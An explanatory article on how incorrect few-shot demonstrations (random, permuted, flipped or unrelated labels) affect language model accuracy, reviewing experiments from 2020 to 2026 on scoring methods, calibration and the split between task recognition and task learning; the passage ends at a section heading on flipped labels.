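# Incorrect few-shot demonstrations and their effect on language model accuracy

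## Few-shot prompts and the ways their labels can be wrong

A few-shot prompt shows a language model several solved examples of a task, then poses a new question of the same kind. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a short example for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. The prompt contains two labelled film reviews and a third for the model to label. The table shows this prompt beside a version with the two labels swapped.

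| Review in the prompt | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Subpar acting. | Negative | Positive |
| Beautiful film. | Positive | Negative |
| Amazing. | (the model answers) | (the model answers) |

With the correct labels, a language model will usually complete the last line with "Positive". The swapped labels make "Negative" more likely, even in a model that labels the same review correctly without examples. The model tends to answer as the examples do, and this tendency usually gets stronger with more examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) measured this effect on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using 40 examples per prompt. Across 14 text classification datasets, its average accuracy was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with systematically wrong ones. Their practical concern is that a model continuing an inexperienced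 programmer's file may repeat the faults already in the code. Most of the early experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models from that time or older.

### From next-token prediction to few-shot answers

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training on a large body of text sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities. To use the model as a classifier, an experimenter writes the prompt so that a label should come next. In the film review prompt, each label follows the word "Sentiment:", and the text ends after the last "Sentiment:". The experimenter then compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative".

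A demonstration is a solved example in the prompt, made up of an input and its answer. In-context learning is the change that demonstrations cause in a model's answers while its weights stay the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, established much of this vocabulary. Its few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit into GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. A one-shot prompt has a single demonstration, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction in plain language.

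Zero-shot accuracy, a model's accuracy when its prompt contains no demonstrations, is the usual measure of what the model can do unaided. But a low zero-shot score can come from an unclear question as well as from missing knowledge. Brown and colleagues point out that even a person may not know what form of answer an instruction calls for without seeing an example. Zero-shot prompts also vary between experiments. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave the model only the input by default.

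Brown and colleagues intended their terms, including "learning", to leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Later work calls the first possibility task learning, in which the model learns a link between inputs and labels that it did not know before. It calls the second task recognition, in which the demonstrations only identify a task the model already knows, and the answers come from its prior, meaning what it would predict from training alone. Wrong labels can distinguish the two, because a model that learns the link from the demonstrations will learn the wrong one, while a model that only recognises the task does not use how the inputs and labels are paired.

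### Kinds of wrong label

Experimenters have corrupted labels in several ways, and the method affects what a result can show. In the table, C is the number of classes in the task.

| Kind of label | Rule for labelling the demonstrations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw each label with equal chances from the task's label set | 1/C on average |
| Partly correct | Keep the true label in a fixed share of demonstrations, replace it in the rest | The chosen share |
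| Permuted | Give every class the name of another class, the same one throughout the prompt | None |
| Flipped | Swap the two labels of a two-class task | None |
| Unrelated | Replace each class name with a word that has no meaning for the task, such as "foo" or "bar" | Does not apply |

Min and colleagues illustrate random labels with financial news, where the classes are positive, neutral and negative. A sentence about growing circulation revenue, which is positive, gets the label "neutral", and a sentence about an undisclosed purchase price, which is neutral, gets "negative". Either sentence could have received the correct label by chance. Their default prompt has 16 demonstrations, so in a two-class task about 8 random labels are right, and roughly four draws out of five give between 6 and 10 correct labels. With six classes, the expected number is between 2 and 3. The wrong labels are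 spread evenly over the other classes on average, so no class of input is paired with one label more often than another.

Random labels remove evidence, while permuted labels supply evidence for a false rule, so the effect of permuted labels can't be inferred from Min and colleagues' finding alone that random labels barely hurt accuracy. A common measure for comparing the conditions is the accuracy gap, which is accuracy with correct demonstrations minus accuracy with incorrect ones. For GPT-J with 40 demonstrations, Halawi and colleagues report a gap of 28 percentage points with permuted labels, 15 with random labels, and 12 when half the labels were correct and half permuted.

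The gap means little when a model cannot do the task. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) therefore separates out cases where performance with the original labels is not significantly better than guessing. It also calculates the gap in log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. Log likelihood drops if that probability falls from 95% to 55%, even though the model's answer, and so its accuracy, stays the same.

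Prompts in which every label is wrong can differ in whether the errors follow a consistent rule. To build partly correct prompts, Min and colleagues choose which demonstrations keep their true label and draw a new wrong label for each of the others. With three classes, one positive sentence may become "neutral" and the next "negative", so if every label is wrong, the only regularity is that no sentence has its true label. Halawi and colleagues apply one cyclic permutation of the labels throughout each prompt. If "positive" becomes "neutral", it does so every time, and a model can learn the false rule completely. In a two-class task, both methods give a mislabelled demonstration the same label, because only one wrong label exists. Flipping half the labels in such a task is equivalent to random labelling, as Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) note in *Larger language models do in-context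 learning differently*. They left a question dataset with six classes out of their flipped-label experiment.

Wei and colleagues use labels unrelated to the task, replacing every "negative" with "foo" and every "positive" with "bar". The examples still follow the original rule, but the label names no longer describe the classes, so a model has to learn the pairing to do the task. Min and colleagues also use unrelated labels, random English words such as "unanimity" and "wave", but assign them to inputs at random, which removes the rule as well.

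Another kind of corruption gives every demonstration the same label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports accuracy of 12% or less under such labels, across four tasks and six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, even when the repeated label is valid for the task. A model that always repeated one valid label would still score 50% on a balanced two-class test, so a figure this low must also reflect the choice of test items or of scoring, and it is not directly comparable with scores under flipped labels.

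### What a score below chance means

Suppose a model answers 90% of two-class questions correctly when its demonstrations are correct. If it follows flipped labels perfectly, it reverses every answer and scores 10%. More generally, let a be the accuracy with correct labels and f the share of questions on which the model reverses its answer. If the model reverses right and wrong answers at the same rate, its new accuracy is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f. For a = 0.9, accuracy is 50% when f is one half.

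If the flipped labels instead only confuse the model, so that it guesses on a share g of the questions, its accuracy is a(1 − g) + 0.5g, which cannot fall below 50% if a is above 50%. Accuracy well below chance therefore shows imitation. Accuracy at chance could mean that the model is guessing on every question or following the demonstrations on half of them. Small test sets also make it harder to tell whether accuracy is really below chance. Wei and colleagues used 100 test questions per dataset, which gives a pure guesser's score a standard deviation of 5 points, so 45% on a single dataset is weak evidence of imitation.

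In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models that saw inverted labels gave the inverted answer for 51.6% of reviews in one film dataset and 52.6% in another, which is about chance. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted label, and no answer can match both when the two differ. The zero therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the models never learn the remapping.

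When a task has many classes, accuracy has little room to fall below chance, which is about 7% for 14 classes, so the errors are more informative than the accuracy. Halawi and colleagues counted how often GPT-J chose exactly the label that the permutation assigns to the true class, and divided this by the rate of a random guesser. Averaged over nine datasets with more than two classes, this ratio rose steadily with the number of demonstrations and had doubled by 40. This suggests that the model was copying the pattern in the demonstrations, because a confused model would spread its errors over all the wrong labels.

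All of this assumes that the experimenter marks answers against the true labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) uses the flipped labels as the answer key in its flipped-label tests, so a perfect imitator that would score 10% against the true labels scores 90%. Comparing such results requires knowing which answer key each experiment used.

### How experimenters score an answer

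Comparing raw label probabilities can give biased results. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the third review in their prompt with the string "N/A", the model should have split its probability evenly between the two labels, but it gave "Positive" 61.8%. They traced such biases to labels that occur often in the prompt, labels near its end, and words that are common in the training text. Reordering four film review demonstrations could move the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters from 54.3% to 93.4%. These effects complicate experiments on wrong labels, because redrawing the labels may change their balance and order as well as their correctness.

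Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for the empty input, then picks the label with the larger result. If the model gives a review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618, or 0.97, for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382, or 1.05, for "Negative", so the answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative".

Halawi and colleagues correct for bias in another way, and the GPT-J figures above use their calibrated accuracy. In a two-class task, they count a question as correct if the true label's probability is higher than that label's median probability over the dataset. For example, a model might give "Positive" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for two favourable reviews, and 0.7 and 0.6 for two unfavourable ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies all four as positive and gets half of them right. With a cut-off at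 the median, 0.75, it gets all four right. With C classes, the threshold is the (C − 1)/C quantile, so in a four-class task the true label's probability has to be in the top quarter of that label's values.

The method relies on balanced classes. It removes a general lean toward one label, but imitation of flipped demonstrations can still be detected, because calibrated accuracy drops below 50% if they push the favourable reviews to the bottom of the "Positive" ranking. Calibrated accuracy also doesn't show what a user would see, since the model in the four-review example would have written "Positive" every time.

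A separate choice is which probability to compute. Direct scoring uses the probability of the label given the input, and channel scoring uses the probability of the input given the label. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, illustrate the difference with the review "A three-hour cinema master class." The direct method compares how probable "It was great" and "It was terrible" are as continuations of the review. The channel method puts each of these verdicts first and compares how probable the review is after it. Bayes' rule connects the two:

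P(label | input) = P(input | label) × P(label) / P(input)

The channel method chooses the label that makes the input most probable, because P(input) is the same for every label and the researchers assume that all labels are equally likely beforehand. In a few-shot channel prompt, each label therefore comes before its input. On eleven datasets with GPT-2, their strongest channel method beat the strongest direct method by 3.1 points in average accuracy and 7.2 points in worst-case accuracy.

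The choice of scoring method also affects how much harm wrong labels appear to do. According to *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), accuracy falls less with each additional wrong label under channel scoring than under direct scoring. The paper hypothesizes that a channel model depends more on its prior and less on the demonstrations because it has to score a whole sentence rather than a short label. A mild effect under channel scoring may therefore understate the effect in ordinary use, where the model reads the question and then writes the answer.

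### The outline of a transformer

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J are transformers, and the explanations of why they follow wrong labels refer to a few of their parts. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has 12,288 entries in the largest GPT-3 model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in that model. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector after any layer is the sum of its starting values and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

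Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head assigns a weight to each position in the text so far and brings a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention can carry information from a demonstration's label to the position where the model forms its answer.

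In the final decoding step, which follows the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Because the residual stream has the same width after every layer, an experimenter can also apply this step to a middle layer to see the model's prediction at that point.

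## Do the labels matter? The random-label experiments

In 2022 Min and colleagues reported that giving demonstrations random labels barely lowers a model's accuracy, though it should lower it a lot if the model learns the task from the demonstrations. Later experiments found much larger effects. The disagreement comes mostly from differences in scoring and prompt length, and from including tasks that the models could hardly do.

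### The 2022 result

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. One, MetaICL, is GPT-2 Large after extra training on many labelled datasets laid out as few-shot prompts. They ran each model with both direct and channel scoring and counted each combination as a separate model, for a total of 12. Of their 26 datasets, 16 were for classification and 10 were multiple-choice, with questions such as "What creates a valley?" and the options feet, rock, water and sand. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and they repeated each test with five different draws of demonstrations. They tested the two largest models on only six datasets, with three draws.

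They scored the multiple-choice tasks by accuracy and the classification tasks by macro-F1. A class's F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, with recall, the share of the class's items that the model labels correctly. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Correct demonstrations usually gave much better scores than no demonstrations. Replacing their labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, depending on the model. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL's scores fell by less than a point. Min and colleagues suspect that its extra training made it rely on simple features of a prompt, such as the format, and ignore how inputs and labels are paired.

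The result held when several details of the experiment changed. Prompts written by hand for each dataset gave similar results to minimal ones. With other numbers of demonstrations, the loss stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points, except in classification with only four demonstrations, where it was 4.4 points. Drawing the random labels in the proportions found in the training data, instead of with equal chances, reduced the loss for GPT-J with channel scoring from 5.0 to 3.5 points. Part of the original loss therefore came from a change in how often each label appeared.

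According to a footnote, GPT-2, GPT-J and a fairseq model with 6.7 billion parameters were not significantly better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets with direct scoring, even when the labels were correct. Random labels could not lower accuracy much in those cases, which weakens the averages as evidence on whether labels matter.

### What demonstrations contribute without correct labels

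Demonstrations with random labels still beat no demonstrations, so they must help in some way other than by supplying correct labels. Min and colleagues looked for the source of the benefit by removing one feature of the demonstrations at a time. They replaced the inputs with sentences from unrelated news text, replaced the labels with random English words, or broke up the input-label pairs.

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect |
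|---|---|
| Random labels from the task's label set | 0 to 5 points below correct labels |
| Random labels, and unrelated news sentences as inputs | In most cases, a further 3 to 16 points lower |
| Random English words as labels | With direct scoring, 5 to 16 points below random labels from the label set; with channel scoring, 0 to 2 points |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to zero-shot, or worse |

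The scoring methods give different results in the third row because only a direct model has to produce the label, so only it benefits from demonstrations that show which labels are allowed.

The format of the pairs mattered even when their content was useless. MetaICL with direct scoring kept 95% of its improvement in classification when the demonstrations were unrelated sentences with random labels from the right label set. A list of the labels alone did much worse. Another variant repeated the test question in every demonstration, each time with a random label, and did worse than most other variants. Min and colleagues think the model treats the repeated text as a separator between the labels.

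"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" concludes that demonstrations mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to format them, while the link between inputs and labels comes from training. If learning is defined strictly as picking up that link from the demonstrations, the findings suggest that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time". The paper adds that few-shot prompting may therefore fail on a task if the model did not learn the link in training.

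### When every label is wrong

Some random labels are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also varied the share of correct labels from 100% down to zero on five classification and four multiple-choice datasets. They report how much of the improvement over zero-shot accuracy remains. A model that scored 40 with no demonstrations, 55 with correct ones and 53.8 with wrong ones would keep 13.8 of 15 points, or 92%. With every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of its improvement in classification and all of it in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice.

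GPT-J in classification was the exception, losing nearly 10 points when every label was wrong, although it still did better than with no demonstrations. This result used channel scoring, which tends to make wrong labels look less harmful.

The loss of nearly 10 points is consistent with the smaller loss from random labels. Random labels are wrong about half the time in a two-class task and about two thirds of the time in a three-class task. If the score falls linearly with the share of wrong labels, random labels cause those same fractions of the loss that occurs when every label is wrong. GPT-J lost 5.0 points with random labels and channel scoring across all the classification datasets. Doubling that gives 10, close to the loss that Min and colleagues measured on the five datasets, three of which have two classes.

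Multiple-choice questions are probably a weaker test of whether labels matter. Swapped labels in a sentiment task give the model a rule it can apply to the next review, but a wrong answer to a question about valleys, such as "sand", gives it no rule for answering a question about sunshine, except perhaps to choose a bad option. A small loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of what happens when wrong labels follow a pattern.

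The finding that random labels barely hurt accuracy supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that, on the tasks and models tested, a prompt can bring out most of the model's existing knowledge without correct labels. A model could produce this result by ignoring the labels, or by using them only when they follow a consistent rule and otherwise relying on its prior. Only a model that ignores the labels would be safe from demonstrations that are wrong in a consistent way.

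### What the averages hide

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with different but equally reasonable choices. They kept the 16 demonstrations and the method of corrupting labels, but used direct scoring, plain accuracy and 17 classification datasets. Their main models were GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters.

Their full results look very different from those of Min and colleagues. Averaged over 16 of the datasets, GPT-J's accuracy was 42% with no demonstrations, 62% with correct labels, 44% with random labels and 31% when every label was wrong. (These averages leave out a dataset on attitudes to feminism because its figures are identical to those for a dataset of medical questions, presumably through a copying error.) Random labels thus removed nearly all of the benefit of the demonstrations, and fully wrong labels made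 accuracy lower than it was with no demonstrations.

The choice of datasets explains only part of the disagreement. Min and colleagues tested entirely wrong labels on five classification datasets. On those datasets, GPT-J's macro-F1 in the new results averages 44 with correct labels, 29 with wrong labels and 30 with no demonstrations. The model, datasets and measure are the same, but wrong labels lower the score more than Min and colleagues found, and demonstrations with wrong labels do not improve on zero-shot. The scoring method is the most likely reason, although the two groups' prompts also differed in small ways.

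To put a number on the effect, Yoo and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set of results:

y = b₀ + b₁s

Here y is accuracy, s is the share of demonstrations with correct labels, and b₀ is the predicted accuracy when every label is wrong. The slope b₁, which they call sensitivity, is the predicted difference in accuracy between all-correct and all-wrong labels. In their own setup, the slope over all 17 datasets was about 0.31, so each additional wrong label in a prompt with 16 demonstrations lowered accuracy by about 1.9 points on average.

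Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent on six of these datasets. The slopes come from the paper's mean accuracies with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% correct labels.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | All wrong | Random | All correct | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 75.5 | 49.4 | 53.6 | 90.3 | 0.38 |
| Financial news | 29.6 | 18.3 | 20.2 | 71.0 | 0.55 |
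| TREC (types of question) | 21.6 | 17.9 | 28.1 | 49.2 | 0.32 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 52.7 | 44.6 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 0.10 |
| Ethos (hate speech about race) | 32.2 | 22.1 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 0.54 |
| Hate speech from a web forum | 89.5 | 14.0 | 64.0 | 80.5 | 0.72 |

The most striking case is the forum dataset. The paper's introduction reports a difference of up to 80 points between correct and fully wrong labels for GPT-J. The mean accuracies over five runs differ by 66 points, still far more than Min and colleagues' averages suggest.

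A low slope usually meant the model could not do the task. Yoo and colleagues compared each slope with the margin by which the model, given correct labels, beat a random baseline. Where the slope was below 0.1, the model usually did little better than the baseline. On RTE, which is close to this case, GPT-J answered 53.7% of the two-class questions correctly when given correct labels, so the labels can have added at most a few of those points. Averaging such datasets with the rest makes labels look less important than they are on tasks where the demonstrations work.

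Whether the labels matter on a given dataset can also depend on the model. On the film reviews, random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 37 points but GPT-NeoX's by only 3, from 88.3% to 84.9%. With every label wrong, GPT-NeoX was still 70.7% accurate. Results also varied widely between draws of the demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 11 points for GPT-NeoX with random labels.

### The effect ratio

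A loss of 10 points means more when demonstrations add 12 points than when they add 40. Yoo and colleagues therefore defined the Ground-truth Label Effect Ratio, which divides the loss from random labels by the total gain from correct demonstrations:

ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

Suppose a model scores 90% with correct labels, 75% with random labels and 60% with no demonstrations. The ratio is (90 − 75) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so half of the gain from demonstrations depends on correct labels. Min and colleagues would report the other half as retained.

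The ratio becomes unstable when demonstrations add little, because the denominator is close to zero. On RTE, GPT-J gained 1.0 point from correct demonstrations and lost 2.7 points when their labels were random, a ratio of 2.6. Yoo and colleagues limit the ratio to between 0 and 1, so RTE would count as 1, the strongest possible effect, based on a difference smaller than the variation between draws.

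The ratio fails in the opposite way on the forum data. GPT-J scored higher with no demonstrations than with correct ones, so the denominator is negative and the ratio is −1.8, which the limit raises to 0. Wrong labels cut accuracy by 66 points, but a reader would take the 0 to mean that labels had no effect. The ratio is useful only where correct demonstrations clearly improve on zero-shot accuracy, as on the Ethos data in the table, where it is 0.5.

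### Imitating how often a label appears

Accuracy is also a poor measure for the hate speech datasets, because one label is much more common than the other. On the forum data, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy was 89.49% and its macro-F1 was 47.23. A model that gave every comment the majority label would get the same scores if that label were correct for 89.49% of comments. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.8949 / (1 + 0.8949), or 0.945, for the majority class and zero for the other, for an average of 0.472. GPT-J's high zero-shot accuracy is therefore not evidence that it can detect hate speech.

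The same problem affects the drop. If a similar majority holds in the training data, about 14 of the 16 comments in a typical prompt belong to the majority class. When every label is wrong, the majority label can appear only on the other two. A model that simply prefers the labels it has seen most often would then stop giving the majority answer. It would score about 10%, compared with GPT-J's 14%, without having learned any false link between comments and labels.

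The pattern is clearer on the Ethos data about race. With correct labels, GPT-J scored 78.16% in all five runs, and its macro-F1 matched that of a model that always gives the majority answer. With every label wrong, it scored 22.1%, almost exactly what it would get by always giving the other answer (21.8%). The labels strongly affected its output, but the model was not telling hateful comments from harmless ones in either case.

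Yoo and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment on the imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of demonstrations from each class. The average slope was 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.19 for GPT-NeoX. Without this correction, GPT-J's average slope on the four hate speech datasets they list was about 0.58. Label frequencies therefore accounted for a large part of the effect on these datasets, but a considerable part remained after balancing.

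In another experiment, the correct labels were shuffled among the demonstrations, which kept the label frequencies the same. This lowered GPT-J's accuracy much less than random labels did, to an average of 57% over the same 16 datasets, compared with 44%. But shuffling leaves most labels correct when one label dominates. If 89% of the labels are the same, about 80% of the demonstrations still have the correct label afterwards, so the higher accuracy could come from the preserved frequencies or from having fewer wrong labels.

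### Probabilities and longer prompts

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), ran the random-label test on three families of open models, LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon. They drew the random labels from the labels in each training set, which roughly preserves the label frequencies. They measured the effect at every prompt length the models could take, up to 140 film reviews for LLaMa-2. This took no more computation than an ordinary test, because a single pass through a long prompt gives the model's prediction for each demonstration's label given all the earlier demonstrations.

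Their main measure was log likelihood. Each value in the table is the average log likelihood with the original labels minus the average with random labels, at the largest number of demonstrations. A positive value means that random labels made the predictions worse. The last four tasks are about the relation between two sentences or questions.

| Task | LLaMa-2 7B | LLaMa-2 13B | LLaMa-2 70B | Falcon 7B | Falcon 7B Instruct | Falcon 40B | Falcon 40B Instruct |
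|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Financial news | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Hate speech | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| News topics | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Medical question pairs | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
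| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| RTE | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| WNLI | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With natural logarithms, a difference of 0.51 means that random labels divide the probability of the true label by about 1.67 on average. A fall from 90% to 54%, for example, would not change the answer in a two-class task. Falcon 40B Instruct comes close to this pattern on the film reviews, where random labels lowered its accuracy by only 6.8 points but made it much less certain.

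The small values in the lower rows mostly come from models that could not do those tasks. When a model beat guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always made its predictions significantly worse.

Lower confidence is not necessarily a fault, however. A careful reader who saw 140 reviews labelled at random would also become less sure what label to expect next. The log likelihoods therefore prove that the models don't ignore the labels, but they don't prove that the models give worse answers. The evidence for that is the drop in accuracy in the same experiment, where LLaMa-2 70B lost 35 points on the film reviews and 24 on the news topics, and Falcon 40B lost 49 on the news topics.

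Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little:

1. They did not measure probabilities.
2. They used 16 demonstrations, and random labels do more damage in longer prompts.
3. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly.
4. On some tasks their models may have been close to guessing.

The lack of probability measures can't explain a disagreement about accuracy. Prompt length is a better explanation. Min and colleagues did vary the number of demonstrations, but for classification they did so only with MetaICL, the model least sensitive to labels, so the test was unlikely to reveal an effect that grows with the number of demonstrations.

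The evidence on model size is mixed. In the table, the effect on film reviews is similar for LLaMa-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, while on RTE it rises from 0.03 to 0.22. The effect on RTE may be greater for the larger model because it is better at the task. Yoo and colleagues found that the slope generally rose with size up to GPT-J's 6 billion parameters, then levelled off through GPT-3. Poor performance with correct labels is the best supported of the four reasons, since Min and colleagues report it in a footnote and Yoo and colleagues also linked low slopes to hard tasks. The choice of channel scoring, which is not on the list, probably mattered too.

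Kossen and colleagues also tested the claim that models learn no new tasks from a prompt. They took 109 private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models who had written each one. The models could not have seen these messages in training, so they could learn whose style was whose only from the labels in the prompt. Every model except Falcon 7B Instruct did better than guessing. This is a single small dataset, but the result refutes the strict form of the claim, because a model that ignored which name went with which message could not have beaten chance.

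### Demonstrations similar to the question

The experiments so far used randomly chosen demonstrations, but in practice developers often search a collection for examples that resemble the question. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) compared ways of choosing 16 demonstrations, using 15 models with up to 30 billion parameters. The best average results came from converting every text into a vector with a separate language model and choosing the demonstrations whose vectors were closest to the question's. In classification, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters did better with similar demonstrations than GPT-NeoX did with random ones.

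If labels hardly mattered, this method would also work with unlabelled examples, since they could be given any label. But when Margatina and colleagues tried it with random labels, performance fell significantly on almost all the datasets in that test. RTE was an exception, as might be expected, since GPT-J hardly beat guessing on it even with correct labels.

A likely reason is that similar texts often have the same label, so the label of a close match is good evidence about the answer, and a model can do well by copying it. Randomizing the labels therefore removes more evidence from similar demonstrations than from randomly chosen ones. Chen, Zhang and Chen (2025) argue in *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning* that searching by similarity alone does not guarantee demonstrations with consistent labels. They report better results on several benchmarks when the selection also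 takes the labels into account.

This limits how far the 2022 result applies to systems that retrieve examples for each question. A wrong label in the collection does the most harm to the questions that most resemble the mislabelled example. An average over randomly chosen demonstrations would not reveal that harm.

### Tests on later models

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) extends the random-label test to state-space models, which store context in a fixed-size memory, and to hybrids that also use attention. It reports that two of these models, Mamba2 (1.3 billion parameters) and Zamba2 (1.2 billion), gained only marginally from correct demonstrations but did significantly worse when the demonstrations were entirely wrong. Wrong labels can therefore harm a model even when correct ones hardly help it, which is also when the effect ratio breaks down.

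*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) gave models a single, correctly labelled demonstration and varied which label it had. The tasks were to judge whether one text follows from another. Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 did best on all three datasets when the demonstration was a case where the text does follow. Mistral did best with other labels. Random labelling changes which labels appear as well as whether they are correct, so some of its effect could come from the choice of labels, even in newer models. Neither this experiment nor the one on state-space models used a frontier model of 2025 or 2026, so they don't show how much accuracy such a model would lose with random labels.

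## Flipped labels: when examples override what the model knows

Flipped labels are a harder test than random ones because they follow a consistent rule that contradicts the model's training, so the model has to answer from either the demonstrations or its prior. Experiments since 2023 consistently show that flipped labels lead many models to give wrong answers where they would otherwise be right. Results differ on how large a model has to be before this happens and whether demonstrations ever override the prior completely.

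### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured task recognition and task learning separately by changing the labels. They define task recognition by what the prediction depends on:

P(answer | question, input-label pairs) = P(answer | question, inputs, labels)

On the right-hand side, the model has all the inputs and labels, but not which label belongs to which input. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would therefore not change the answers of a model that only recognises the task.

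| Setting | Wording of the prompt | Labels | Ability it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Natural, with words that fit the task | Correct | Both |
| Random | Natural, as above | Drawn at random from the task's label set | Task recognition |
| Abstract | Minimal, with no hint of the task | Numbers, letters or symbols, one for each class | Task learning |

The abstract labels are unrelated labels, like "foo" and "bar" above. Pan and colleagues found that even a digit can carry some meaning, with "0" leaning toward "negative". They drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt so that such leanings cancel out on average.

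"What In-Context Learning 'Learns' In-Context" tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, an open model family from Meta, on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly level across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations, and even very small models did better than guessing. With 8 demonstrations, the GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat the random baseline by about 10 points, and the OPT model of the same size beat it by about 5. With abstract labels, small models did about as badly with many demonstrations as with few, while large models kept improving. At 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and OPT with 66 billion matched the accuracy they had with correct natural labels. LLaMA with 65 billion did not come as close. Accuracy improved more steeply in sentiment analysis than in the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

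However, random labels probably don't isolate recognition in a large model. If the model can learn from the pairs, random pairs may mislead it, and its accuracy could stay level because better recognition offsets the greater damage from the noise. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the abstract setting too. A model may connect "0" and "1" to a distinction between favourable and unfavourable that it learned in training, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition. In that case, the model learns from the prompt only what each symbol stands for.

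The split between task recognition and task learning still explains much of the dispute over random labels. Min and colleagues mostly used smaller models and short prompts, where recognition supplies most of the benefit. With larger models and longer prompts, accuracy keeps rising with correct labels but not with random ones. But model size can't explain every result. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, random labels removed nearly all of the benefit of demonstrations for GPT-J, which has only 6 billion parameters. Kossen and colleagues also dispute Pan and colleagues' finding that random labels make no significant difference to small models, citing their own log likelihood results.

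Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities across saved copies of several open models from different points in training. They counted the abilities as competing when accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels moved in opposite directions between two copies, by more than one point each. This happened in every model they examined, and more than half the time in some. Two quantities that changed independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of competition. A second measure divides the loss in one ability by the gain in the other. In the Pythia models, which differ in size but share training data, this ratio fell sharply as size increased, with one exception. This fits the idea that a larger model can hold a strong prior and still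 learn from the prompt.

### Flipped labels in five model families

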